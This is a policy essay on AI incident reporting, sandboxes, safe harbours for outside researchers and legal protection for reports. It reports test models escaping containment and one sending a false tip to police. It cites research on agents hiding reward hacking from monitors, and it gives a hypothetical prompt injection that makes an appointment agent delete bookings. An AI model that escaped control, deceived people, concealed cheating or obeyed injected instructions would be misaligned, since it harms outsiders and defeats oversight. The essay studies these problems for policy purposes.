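The AI Airlock is a sandbox for medical AI that the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, opened in 2024. The MHRA named five technologies for the pilot that December and seven for a second round in 2025. Joining does not count as approval, and the ordinary rules for medical devices still apply.

The pilot's subjects were closer to incident reporting than those of most sandboxes. It covered how to detect when a model invents facts, how to explain the model's output to doctors, and how a hospital can notice that a product has become less accurate since it went on sale. The MHRA has published reports on the pilot for other developers to use.

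The Airlock attracted companies without offering immunity or lower fines. The companies wanted to know what evidence the regulator would accept, which a medical device company needs to know before it can sell anything. Advice alone may be less attractive to AI developers that can release a product without approval.

### Did financial sandboxes make anything safer?

Supporters of AI sandboxes often cite the one the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016 for financial technology. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it than comparable companies did. They also became about 50% more likely to raise any capital at all.

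The Future of Life Institute reports that companies that completed testing successfully received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that the sandbox cut the average authorisation time by 40%. Selection probably explains much of the gap between 15% and 6.6 times. The regulator admits promising companies to the sandbox, and those that finish successfully are more promising still, so many would have attracted investors without it.

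None of these figures measures safety. Investors may favour a sandbox company because its product is safer or because a regulator seems unlikely to shut it down. Faster authorisation could mean that the regulator already knew the product well or that it looked less closely. The Regulatory Review reports critics' concern that a sandbox can make companies appear legitimate without dealing with risks to the wider system.

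To test whether sandboxes protect customers, researchers would compare losses, complaints or injuries among customers of sandbox companies with those among customers of similar companies outside. To test the effect on incident reporting, they would also need to know whether participants told the regulator about failures they would otherwise have hidden. The financial studies did not measure either effect. They give AI regulators reason to expect more investment and quicker approvals, but not yet to expect companies to be more open about their failures.

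### What should a test bed agreement settle?

The best public starting point is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The document lists ten voluntary practices, from designing controls before a test to telling the government and the public about an incident. Companies that form a test bed could make these practices binding on members by writing them into their contract.

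Containment comes first. The agencies advise companies to limit an agent's access to a short list of approved destinations, send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway, discard infrastructure after one use, and have a quick way to stop the agent. They tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The gateway itself can be the weak point, as when OpenAI's models reached the internet through a flaw in the software meant to control their downloads.

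The agreement should also specify who monitors the agent and who can stop it. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems for monitoring because of the volume of data. The federal agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone, and want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project after hearing about the risks. In a shared test bed, the operator should be able to stop a test without asking the company paying for it.

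A test also needs the consent of anyone whose systems it will touch. If the clinic's developer wants to test its agent with the hospital's software, the hospital can agree in writing to specified accounts, systems and hours, and name someone to call if the test goes wrong. Computer intrusion laws depend on authorisation, so this document can determine whether the test is a crime. It covers only what it names, and the hospital cannot consent for its software supplier or for another hospital that shares the network.

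The agreement should set a log retention period before testing starts, because a company that shortens it after an incident will appear to be destroying evidence. Hoefer notes that the agencies recommend tamper-resistant logs, along with an after-action report and stronger controls before testing resumes. If the operator keeps a copy of the logs, a developer cannot alter or delete its own without being noticed, but a plaintiff can also demand the logs from the operator. The members need to accept that risk openly, because a test bed that deleted its logs early to avoid lawsuits could not explain its failures.

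Members also need to agree on rights in shared tools. One company might contribute a realistic copy of a hospital's computer system, and another might find and repair a flaw in it. The contract should let every member use the repaired version. It should also control where members store the answers to test questions, since a model that finds them can pass without the ability that the test measures. Some tools need no such terms, such as Inspect, the model-testing software that the UK's AI Security Institute gives away under an open-source licence.

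The release of results may be the hardest term to agree on. The EU lets a developer veto publication of the exit report, which makes joining safer but lets the most useful failures stay secret. A test bed could instead publish a short account of every serious failure after a fixed period, such as 90 days, without naming the developer. The developer could ask for a delay while it repaired a flaw, but could not block publication.

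The agencies have not finished dividing these responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists sharing incident information and dividing duties between developers, deployers and users as subjects for future work.

### The outsider who never agreed

Even a carefully drafted agreement covers only the organisations that sign it. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. According to Hoefer, Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. No developer would have thought to ask a police department for consent, because nobody expected the model to contact one.

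Johnson reports that Google and Meta also disclosed escapes in the summer of 2026, and that many researchers at frontier companies thought hundreds or even thousands more were possible. Poor monitoring would explain why nobody has counted them.

The October practices help outsiders a little. The agencies want developers to coordinate with affected parties and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The channel would help a victim that notices strange activity and suspects a particular developer, but many victims notice nothing. The practices are also voluntary and give victims no right to compensation. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed".

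The members of a test bed can, however, give outsiders new rights. They could promise that if a test system enters another organisation's computers, they will notify that organisation within a day of discovering the intrusion and pay for the clean-up without requiring proof of negligence. An insurance policy or a common fund could cover the cost. Under such a promise, Hugging Face could have quickly recovered the cost of rebuilding its machines and kept its right to sue OpenAI for anything more.

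## What protects outside researchers who find flaws?

An outside researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system depends mostly on the developer's promise not to sue. Many developers make that promise to people who look for ordinary security holes, but fewer extend it to people who test how a model behaves. Fewer still promise not to close the researcher's account. The US Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute good-faith security research, but the policy may not cover all research on AI. In 2024, the US government refused to exempt such research from a copyright law.

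### A student tests the appointment agent

Suppose a graduate student opens an account on the developer's demonstration site, where the clinic's appointment agent manages a test calendar. The student hides an instruction in a booking request, which the agent follows, deleting a week of test appointments. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hijacks an AI system through text the system reads while it works.

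The student has hurt nobody and has no incident to confess, but broke a contract by finding the flaw, because the developer's terms of use forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. The developer could close the account, sue for breach of contract, or bring a claim under computer intrusion law, this time as the victim. It could also try Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

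A developer that reports its own incident worries about regulators and injured people, but the student worries about the developer, which is also the only company that can fix the agent. Use protection would not help the student much, because the developer's logs already contain every prompt. The student needs the developer to promise not to sue, and probably also not to cut off the student's account, since a researcher who loses access may have to abandon other projects too.

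### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed both promises. It reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. The safe harbours that companies offered mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to let users appeal against a suspension.

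The team knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. This happened most often at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. One of these researchers, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that the generator could produce what looked like plagiarised images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts without warning or explanation. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

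This is good evidence that suspensions happened, but not of how often. The paper gives no count and withholds most details to protect the researchers. Its authors note that they heard mainly from people who had gone ahead with such research, not from those deterred by the risk. They cite no case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher. Their closest example is OpenAI's claim in 2024, when the New York Times was suing it, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT.

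Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under computer intrusion law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of use that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

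Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts. If it suspended an account, it would offer a transparent appeal and restore the account if the suspension was a mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the findings might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid disrupting systems or harming users. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, tell the company and delete their copies.

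The paper's most important condition is that the developer must not be the sole judge of good faith. If the developer sued the student, the student could show a court that the research had followed the published rules. A promise that the developer could withdraw by declaring that the student had acted in bad faith would offer much less protection.

### What security researchers already have

The proposal borrows from coordinated disclosure, a practice that software researchers and companies have developed over about three decades. The researcher reports a flaw privately to the company, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them prepare fixes together.

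In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the computer intrusion law. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to improve security or safety.

It is unclear how much AI research the term "security flaw" covers. The student's prompt injection probably counts as one, since an attacker could use it to destroy a clinic's data. A second student who tests whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice may not be looking for a security flaw. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, had pressed the department for guidance on AI. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, she said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".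 The policy also leaves developers free to sue.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses from Section 1201 of copyright law. Security researchers won an exemption this way, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for one covering research into bias in generative AI. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner endorsed an exemption for research on AI safety and trustworthiness.

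The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption from Section 1201 in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not remove them. This fits the student's problem, because a copyright exemption would not reopen a closed account. Klyman and colleagues had themselves warned that an exemption would not be enough, since researchers could still face claims under computer intrusion law. But the refusal also left unclear whether bypassing a model's safeguards violates Section 1201. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

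### What developers promise

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. The July 2024 version of its bounty rules extends the protection to "model issues research" that follows the policy. But OpenAI would not normally pay for such findings, because safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

In March 2026, OpenAI started paying for reports of some flaws through a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if the attack works at least half the time. If OpenAI had made the appointment agent, the student's finding might qualify. An attack that worked one time in five would not qualify, even though it could still cause many patients to lose their appointments.

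The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns for certain kinds. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes one campaign that offers $25,000 for a single technique that gets a model to answer five forbidden questions about biology. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic also separates security from model behaviour. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the vulnerabilities it covers, although the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy also excludes jailbreaks. In both policies, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues criticised this kind of discretion in 2024. Neither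 policy commits Anthropic to keeping a researcher's account open.

Researchers who want clear permission to attack Anthropic's models can apply to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Those accepted get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest protected model and up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's express consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has fixed.

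That restriction could keep participants from warning other developers. Under its public disclosure policy, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting a similar vulnerability to another company. But a participant in the private programme who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's permission before telling the competitor, though Anthropic may well give it.

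The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared other developers' programmes in July 2025 and found them narrower. Google accepted some prompt attacks and attempts to extract training data, but not jailbreaks. Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, and DeepSeek had none. However, a company can protect research without paying a bounty for it.

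In January 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company using its platform can adopt. It covers good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so the student with the medical chatbot would also qualify. The table compares the statement with the 2024 proposal and Anthropic's public policies.

| Question | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's statement | Anthropic's public policies |
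|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover jailbreak research? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the company promise not to sue? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for research it covers |
| Does the company waive its terms of use? | Yes, for the research | Yes, on a limited basis | No express waiver |
| Who decides what counts as good faith? | Not the company alone | Not specified | Anthropic alone |
| Can the researcher appeal against a suspension? | Yes | No express right | No express right |
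| Will the company help if someone else sues? | Yes, by confirming good faith | Yes, on request | No promise |

HackerOne's statement nearly matches the legal half of the 2024 proposal but omits most of the technical half. A researcher could argue that a company that has waived its terms has no reason to close their account, but the statement gives them no right to a hearing. It protects researchers only once a company adopts it, and Anthropic's HackerOne listing in May 2026 did not show that Anthropic had done so.

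A company's safe harbour also binds only that company. The developer of the appointment agent probably built it on another company's model, whose terms may forbid the same test. If the student moved from the demonstration site to the clinic's real calendar, the clinic could complain too. The student would then need permission from all three.

### Reporting one flaw to many companies

The student also has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Researchers whose findings affected several companies often had to enter much the same information in several forms.

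FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to remove that repetition. It begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether an attacker could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The student would answer no, yes and no, and the form would classify the finding as a vulnerability. If the agent had deleted real appointments after an attack, the finding would be classified as a security incident. A flaw that has caused no harm and that an attacker couldn't use counts as a hazard.

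Later questions depend on these answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can fill in up to 30, including the model's version, the steps that reproduce the flaw, and any plans to publish. The software then suggests recipients, such as the developer, the CERT Coordination Center and a public incident database. The student can send the report to any of them or download it. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy. Recipients get the report in a format their software can read.

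If the student answers yes to the third question, the form blocks the report and directs the student to specialist authorities. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone who wants to report it, and few of the 12 existing systems warn people about this.

A report can be used against the researcher who files it. An early version of the form had a field called "policy violations", which the designers renamed "potential policy violations" after a complaint that it implied wrongdoing by the reporter. In their sample report, about extracting part of an OpenAI model, they acknowledge in this field that the attack may have broken OpenAI's terms of service. A researcher who fills in the field that way still gives every recipient a written admission, and some recipients may not have promised any protection. Contact details are optional, which helps, but an account's logs may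 still identify the researcher. Longpre and colleagues accept that the tool does not settle questions of liability and call safe harbours "essential".

So far, the team has evaluated only whether people can use the form. It consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used a prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier. They found that the form had ambiguous terms, lacked some "unknown" options and gave them no place to explain an uploaded file. The team fixed these problems. It left for future work the question of whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, quicker sorting or better coordination.

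### Can research be a cover for misuse?

Developers have a serious reason to hesitate over a technical safe harbour, because someone testing whether a model will help to make a biological weapon types the same questions as someone who wants the weapon. Closing both accounts stops useful research, but having to leave both open would help the person who wants the weapon. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that telling the two apart is a challenge for the safe harbour.

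The legal safe harbour is easier to defend because it applies only if the researcher obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, which a court can check afterwards. It offers little to criminals, since they lose its protection once the crime is proved. HackerOne's definition of good faith also gives examples of conduct that may not qualify, such as withholding findings until the company pays or copying a model to build a competing product.

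For accounts, the 2024 paper suggests that researchers register before they start. They would give their name, institution, access key, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. If the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would check three things:

- whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution
- whether the prompts match the registered plan
- whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.

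The company could suspend an unregistered account at once. It could also suspend a registered one if it still had concerns, but would have to tell the researcher's institution why. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days. Alternatively, universities and non-profits could approve researchers themselves and take responsibility for any misuse committed with their access keys.

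These conditions address much of the objection, because the company can still act immediately when it sees something alarming. But they also make the technical safe harbour weaker than it sounds. It amounts to a right to a prompt and fair hearing, and a researcher with a deadline may lose a month's work while waiting for one.

The first check also favours people with university posts. Southen, the artist whose suspensions are part of the case for the proposal, might have failed it. Longpre and colleagues would also let non-profit research groups vouch for people, which could help an independent researcher who has contacts at one.

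In their memo to Congress, Klyman and colleagues argue that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because a researcher may publish a working jailbreak before anyone can fix it, and a jailbreak can take longer to fix than a software bug. The 2024 paper is more careful and concedes that the trade-off between wider research and misuse deserves more empirical study.

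Developers also have less admirable reasons to keep outsiders away. An outsider's finding can be embarrassing and expensive, as it was for Anthropic when it had to shut down Claude Fable 5. According to the memo, several companies said they would not change their policies until the government made them.

In the memo, Klyman and colleagues therefore asked Congress to protect research on generative AI through the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which already included a safe harbour for research on social media. A law could protect the student against the model's maker and the clinic as well as the agent's developer. It could also deal with tests that no company can authorise, such as checking whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material, where a successful test may itself be a crime.

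## Do legal protections produce more reports and safer systems?

Legal protection makes reporting less risky, so it should produce more reports, and evidence from hospitals and environmental law loosely supports this. There is much less evidence that it prevents harm. In the most informative study, American industrial sites had fewer accidental toxic releases after disclosing their own violations, but sites with poor records showed no clear improvement. The usual objections to protection are much stronger against immunity than against use protection, which limits how a report can be used against whoever filed it.

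### When does it pay to report?

A company that discovers an incident can report it or stay silent. Reporting has a total cost R, including penalties, lawsuits and lost customers. If the company stays silent, someone finds out with probability d, and the company then faces a larger cost, P. A company that thinks only about money will report if R is less than d times P.

Suppose R is $20 million, P is $100 million and d is 10%. (All figures in this example and the table are invented.) Silence then costs the company $10 million on average, which is less than the cost of reporting. Reporting becomes cheaper than silence if a safe harbour cuts R to $8 million. It also does if R stays at $20 million but better detection raises d to 25%, because silence then costs $25 million on average.

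| Situation (P is always $100 million) | Cost of reporting (R) | Chance of discovery (d) | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice | Average cost of an incident to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $20 million | 10% | $10 million | Silence | $10 million |
| Use protection | $8 million | 10% | $10 million | Report | $8 million |
| Better detection, no protection | $20 million | 25% | $25 million | Report | $20 million |
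| Immunity | $1 million | 10% | $10 million | Report | $1 million |
| Use protection, almost no detection | $8 million | 1% | $1 million | Silence | $1 million |

Protection and detection are partial substitutes because either can lead the company to report. But protection weakens the company's incentive to prevent incidents, while better detection strengthens it. The last column shows what an incident costs the company if it makes the cheaper choice. Use protection lowers this cost slightly, immunity nearly eliminates it, and better detection doubles it.

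The bottom row is the most worrying for AI. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent at little risk. It reported them anyway, perhaps because it valued its reputation for openness. A fuller calculation would subtract the value of that reputation from R. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) suggest lowering R further by offering companies something useful in return for reporting, such as technical support or data from the rest of the industry. They also warn that voluntary systems can miss many events even when they protect reporters.

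A company must also know about an incident before it can report it. The evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg (2026) writes in *Fixed or just hidden?* that OpenAI recognised the agents in Hugging Face's systems as its own only after Hugging Face announced the breach. Some companies may prefer not to look for incidents, because an internal audit also creates evidence against them, as Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. They would still have this reason not to look if a safe harbour protected only the final report.

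### Can penalties encourage concealment?

Raising the penalty, P, should also make silence less attractive, but it can make hiding the incident more attractive. Suppose a new law raises P from $100 million to $250 million. If the chance of discovery, d, is 10%, silence now costs the company $25 million on average, so reporting, at $20 million, is cheaper. But if the company can cut d to 4% by spending $8 million on hiding the incident, hiding costs $18 million on average and is cheaper still. Under the old penalty, the company would not have paid to hide the incident, because hiding would have cost $12 million on average and simply saying nothing $10 million.

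Hochberg's paper, published in November 2026, finds a similar effect in a model of AI agents in training rather than companies. An agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that it cannot do the task. A monitor catches concealed cheating less often than open cheating, and the agent loses its reward when caught. The agent does better by concealing its cheating than by cheating openly whenever the difference between the two detection rates is greater than the cost of concealment, measured as a share of the reward. For example, if the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, the agent does better by concealing as long as the cost is below 60% of the reward.

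This is not evidence of how companies behave, because training pushes an agent towards whatever earns a reward, while an executive may fear prison or feel responsible for the victims.

The paper gives more useful guidance on how to report a repair. A developer that penalises a model for cheating may honestly report that the cheating has stopped, when the model has only learned to hide it. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs. In 119 of them, the model scored low on a test for signs of deception, yet in 75 of those its code passed the visible tests much more often than the full set, which included hidden ones. A low score on the deception test is therefore weak evidence of a repair. The runs do not show that penalties cause concealment, since the largest gaps between the two pass rates were less common under higher penalties. Hochberg wants developers to tell an independent body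 how they fixed each incident and whether a separate monitor confirmed the fix.

### Did protection increase medical reporting?

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to approved patient safety organisations, and generally keeps that material out of court. It does not cover patients' medical records, which patients can still use as evidence. The Act is one of the closest precedents for limiting how incident reports can be used against the companies that file them.

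The effect of legal protections on the number of reports from American hospitals is hard to measure, because there was no common national count of errors before the protections began. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining voluntary and mandatory reporting.

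*Effects of the Italian Law on Patient Safety and Health Professional Responsibilities* identifies Denmark as the first European country with a comprehensive patient safety law, in 2004. The law required health workers to report errors and also stopped employers and authorities from punishing them for what they reported, so it is hard to tell whether the duty or the protection caused any rise in reports. Comparing Denmark with other countries is also difficult because they collect different reports. Denmark accepts reports of almost any event that may affect patient safety, while Poland and Hungary require reports only of particular types of event, according to *Adverse event reporting in healthcare*.

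*Effects of a special continuous quality improvement in nursing* found that the number of reported adverse events rose significantly after a hospital introduced a direct reporting system and promised not to punish staff. But the hospital also set up a team to improve nursing quality, which may have encouraged staff to report. Duke University's health system in North Carolina receives about 1,600 reports a month through a confidential system that state law protects, according to *Towards the creation of a flexible classification scheme*. Staff might have filed many of these reports even without the law.

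These studies are consistent with the survey in which most physicians said they would report more if courts could not demand the reports. None of the studies isolates the effect of legal protection, and they concern individual doctors and nurses, who have different worries from a company's board.

### What did companies disclose about pollution?

Environmental law offers better evidence about companies. In the early 1990s several American companies found that they were breaking emissions rules, told regulators and received large fines. This discouraged other companies from reporting violations. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded with its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that disclose their own violations.

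The policy divides a fine into a punitive part, based on the seriousness of the violation, and a part that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules. A company can avoid the whole punitive part if it finds the violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent a repeat. If it finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the punitive part falls by 75%. For example, if a fine would be $150,000, including $50,000 for the saving, a company that meets every condition pays $50,000, and one that found the violation by chance pays $75,000. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

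By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA called use of the policy "widespread". Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 cases disclosed under the policy, containing about 3,400 violations, with thousands of cases that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but 17.0% of those the EPA found itself. One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA also proposed smaller fines, before any reduction, in the self-disclosed cases, which suggests that those violations were less serious.

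This is partly a result of the policy's own rules, which exclude the most harmful violations. Some paperwork also matters a great deal, such as records that warn fire crews a building contains acid. But the pattern is also what we would expect if companies weigh the risks of reporting. Reduced penalties encourage them to report violations that carry little risk to admit, while a company with a serious violation may still fear lawsuits or prosecution. An AI regulator could likewise collect thousands of reports and learn very little about the failures that concern it most.

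### Did disclosure make the sites safer?

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tested whether sites that used the EPA's policy later had fewer accidents. They matched each site that disclosed a violation with others in the same industry that had the same recent history of inspections, violations and enforcement. Of the 19,986 sites in the full sample, 688 had disclosed. For sites that had to report toxic releases, they compared the number of releases outside normal operations, such as those from ruptured tanks, before and after disclosure.

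| Sites that disclosed | Change in accidental releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Poor recent record | No statistically significant change | No statistically significant change |

The changes are relative to similar sites that did not disclose. Across all the sites that disclosed, releases fell by about 0.35 a year, from an average of 1.7 in the sample beforehand. The version published three years later, Toffel and Short (2011), also found that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after disclosing.

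This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the effect of legal protection, because the policy was open to the comparison sites too. The study shows only what happened after a site chose to disclose. A site might have disclosed more and spilled less because it hired a better environmental manager, and matching sites on past records can't rule that out. The companies also reported the releases themselves, but that probably doesn't explain the fall, since a site that audits itself more carefully should notice more releases.

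The result for sites with poor records matters most for AI policy. A careless company may accept a lower penalty without becoming more careful. Regulators seem to have understood this, because they did not significantly reduce inspections at those sites. Toffel and Short also cite earlier findings that sites were more likely to disclose after regulators paid them more attention. Not every study of the policy has found this, but the finding fits the idea that legal protection works better when failing to report is risky.

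### More reports or more incidents?

Suppose an AI developer has ten incidents one year and reports three. A safe harbour takes effect, and the next year the developer has eight incidents and reports six. An outsider who sees only the reports might conclude that the developer's systems have become twice as dangerous, even though incidents have fallen.

Gailmard and colleagues point out that people can also learn little from reports about the size of a risk unless they know how much a system is used. If one developer reports six incidents in one million tasks and a second reports 12 in four million, the second has twice as many reports but half the rate.

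Regulators can discourage reporting by using the number of reports to judge safety. English regulators have used incident reports to assess the safety of hospitals, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015). A hospital that expects a bad assessment for reporting more has a reason to report less, even if the law protects every report from lawsuits.

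The evidence from aviation has the same gap. Gailmard and colleagues credit NASA's confidential reporting system with greatly improving the industry's safety culture. But Toffel and Short quote a 2004 GAO finding that neither NASA nor the FAA had a formal national programme to measure the system's overall effectiveness. NASA's alerts have led to fixes for particular hazards, but its report counts cannot show how many accidents the system has prevented.

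### Do victims lose evidence?

If a court excludes a developer's report, an injured person may lose a case they would have won with it. Supporters of legal protection can reply that the report might not exist without that protection. In that case, excluding it leaves the injured person no worse off, and a regulator learns something that may prevent another injury.

That is a good defence of use protection, provided the victim can still obtain the developer's other records. The defence is weaker for reports that companies would have written anyway. If a rule had barred LASST from using OpenAI's technical report, which the company published under intense public pressure, plaintiffs would have lost evidence and the public might have gained nothing.

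The defence also weakens if the protection covers internal investigations. Pfaff and Sanchirico list 25 American states that, by August 2001, had laws keeping companies' environmental audits out of court, and 20 of them also offered some immunity. The EPA was happy to reduce fines, but it condemned such laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to withdraw regulatory authority from states that adopted them. In the clinic case, an audit privilege could cover the engineer's memo as well as the report, and the patient might have no other evidence.

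The reply fails completely under immunity, because the patient loses the claim even if the clinic's own records prove it. A similar concern led 64 advocacy groups to oppose a bill that would let financial firms using AI request waivers from consumer and civil rights laws (NCLC, *AI sandbox bill would lead to lending discrimination, consumer harm*, 2025). Immunity would be easier to defend if victims had another source of compensation. Denmark compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence, so they lose less when a report is confidential.

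### Will companies take less care?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to hold AI developers "liable for what they build and generate", and urged Congress not to give them "a blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, Pringle reported that Bessent had called the Hugging Face breach the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

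Bessent attacked a broader request than Anthropic had made. Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies, though OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI. Bessent did not discuss protection for incident reports. The White House's December memo is compatible with his position insofar as it leaves private lawsuits alone.

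Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, gives a fuller version of the argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Teachout argues that liability deters companies partly because investors will not fund a product likely to bring ruinous lawsuits. Liability made cars safer, and lawsuits forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Teachout is arguing against exemptions from competition law, a special AI regulator and federal limits on state law, but the reasoning applies to any safe harbour that lets a company avoid paying for the harm it causes.

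But liability deters a company only if someone discovers the harm. In the invented example, use protection reduces the average cost of an incident to the company from $10 million to $8 million, which weakens deterrence slightly but produces a report that others can learn from. Requiring the company to fix the fault could make up for some of that loss. Accidental releases also fell among sites that used the EPA's policy, which is some evidence that lower fines need not make companies careless.

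Immunity reduces the $10 million to $1 million, and on that point Bessent and Teachout have the better argument. Teachout adds that companies can share safety information without an exemption from competition law. That is mostly true, but a developer may still fear that a plaintiff will use what it shares.

### Reporting to gain cover

A company might report trivial problems to look responsible, or report a serious one only when it knows a lawsuit is coming. The 511 violations involving GTE's batteries show how easily disclosures of minor problems can inflate a total.

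Conditions on legal protection can prevent much of this. The EPA does not reduce penalties for a company that discloses only after the government or a plaintiff has prompted it. Use protection also does little to help a company that reports in bad faith, since a last-minute report does not affect the plaintiff's other evidence.

With immunity, the same report could wipe out a $100 million claim. A legislature could add strict conditions to stop companies from escaping such large claims just by filing a report. But stricter and vaguer conditions make a company less certain that it qualifies, which gives it less reason to report. For example, Gailmard and colleagues would deny protection for wilful negligence or misconduct. A developer that ignored a known fault could not be sure whether that exclusion applied until a court decided.

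### Can the regulator stay independent?

A regulator that relies on companies to volunteer information may become reluctant to offend them. It may also come under political pressure. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

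Teachout's answer is to spread enforcement among state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, so that companies cannot escape the law by winning over one federal agency. Use protection suits this approach because California, for example, could still sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach using evidence from Hugging Face, even if a federal agency held a protected report and did nothing with it.

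Immunity would prevent other enforcers from acting, so a single lenient regulator could let a company escape punishment entirely. Sending reports to a body that cannot punish anyone, as aircraft pilots do, would not solve this. Even if that body were fully independent, nobody else could act if it missed something.

### What can secrecy hide?

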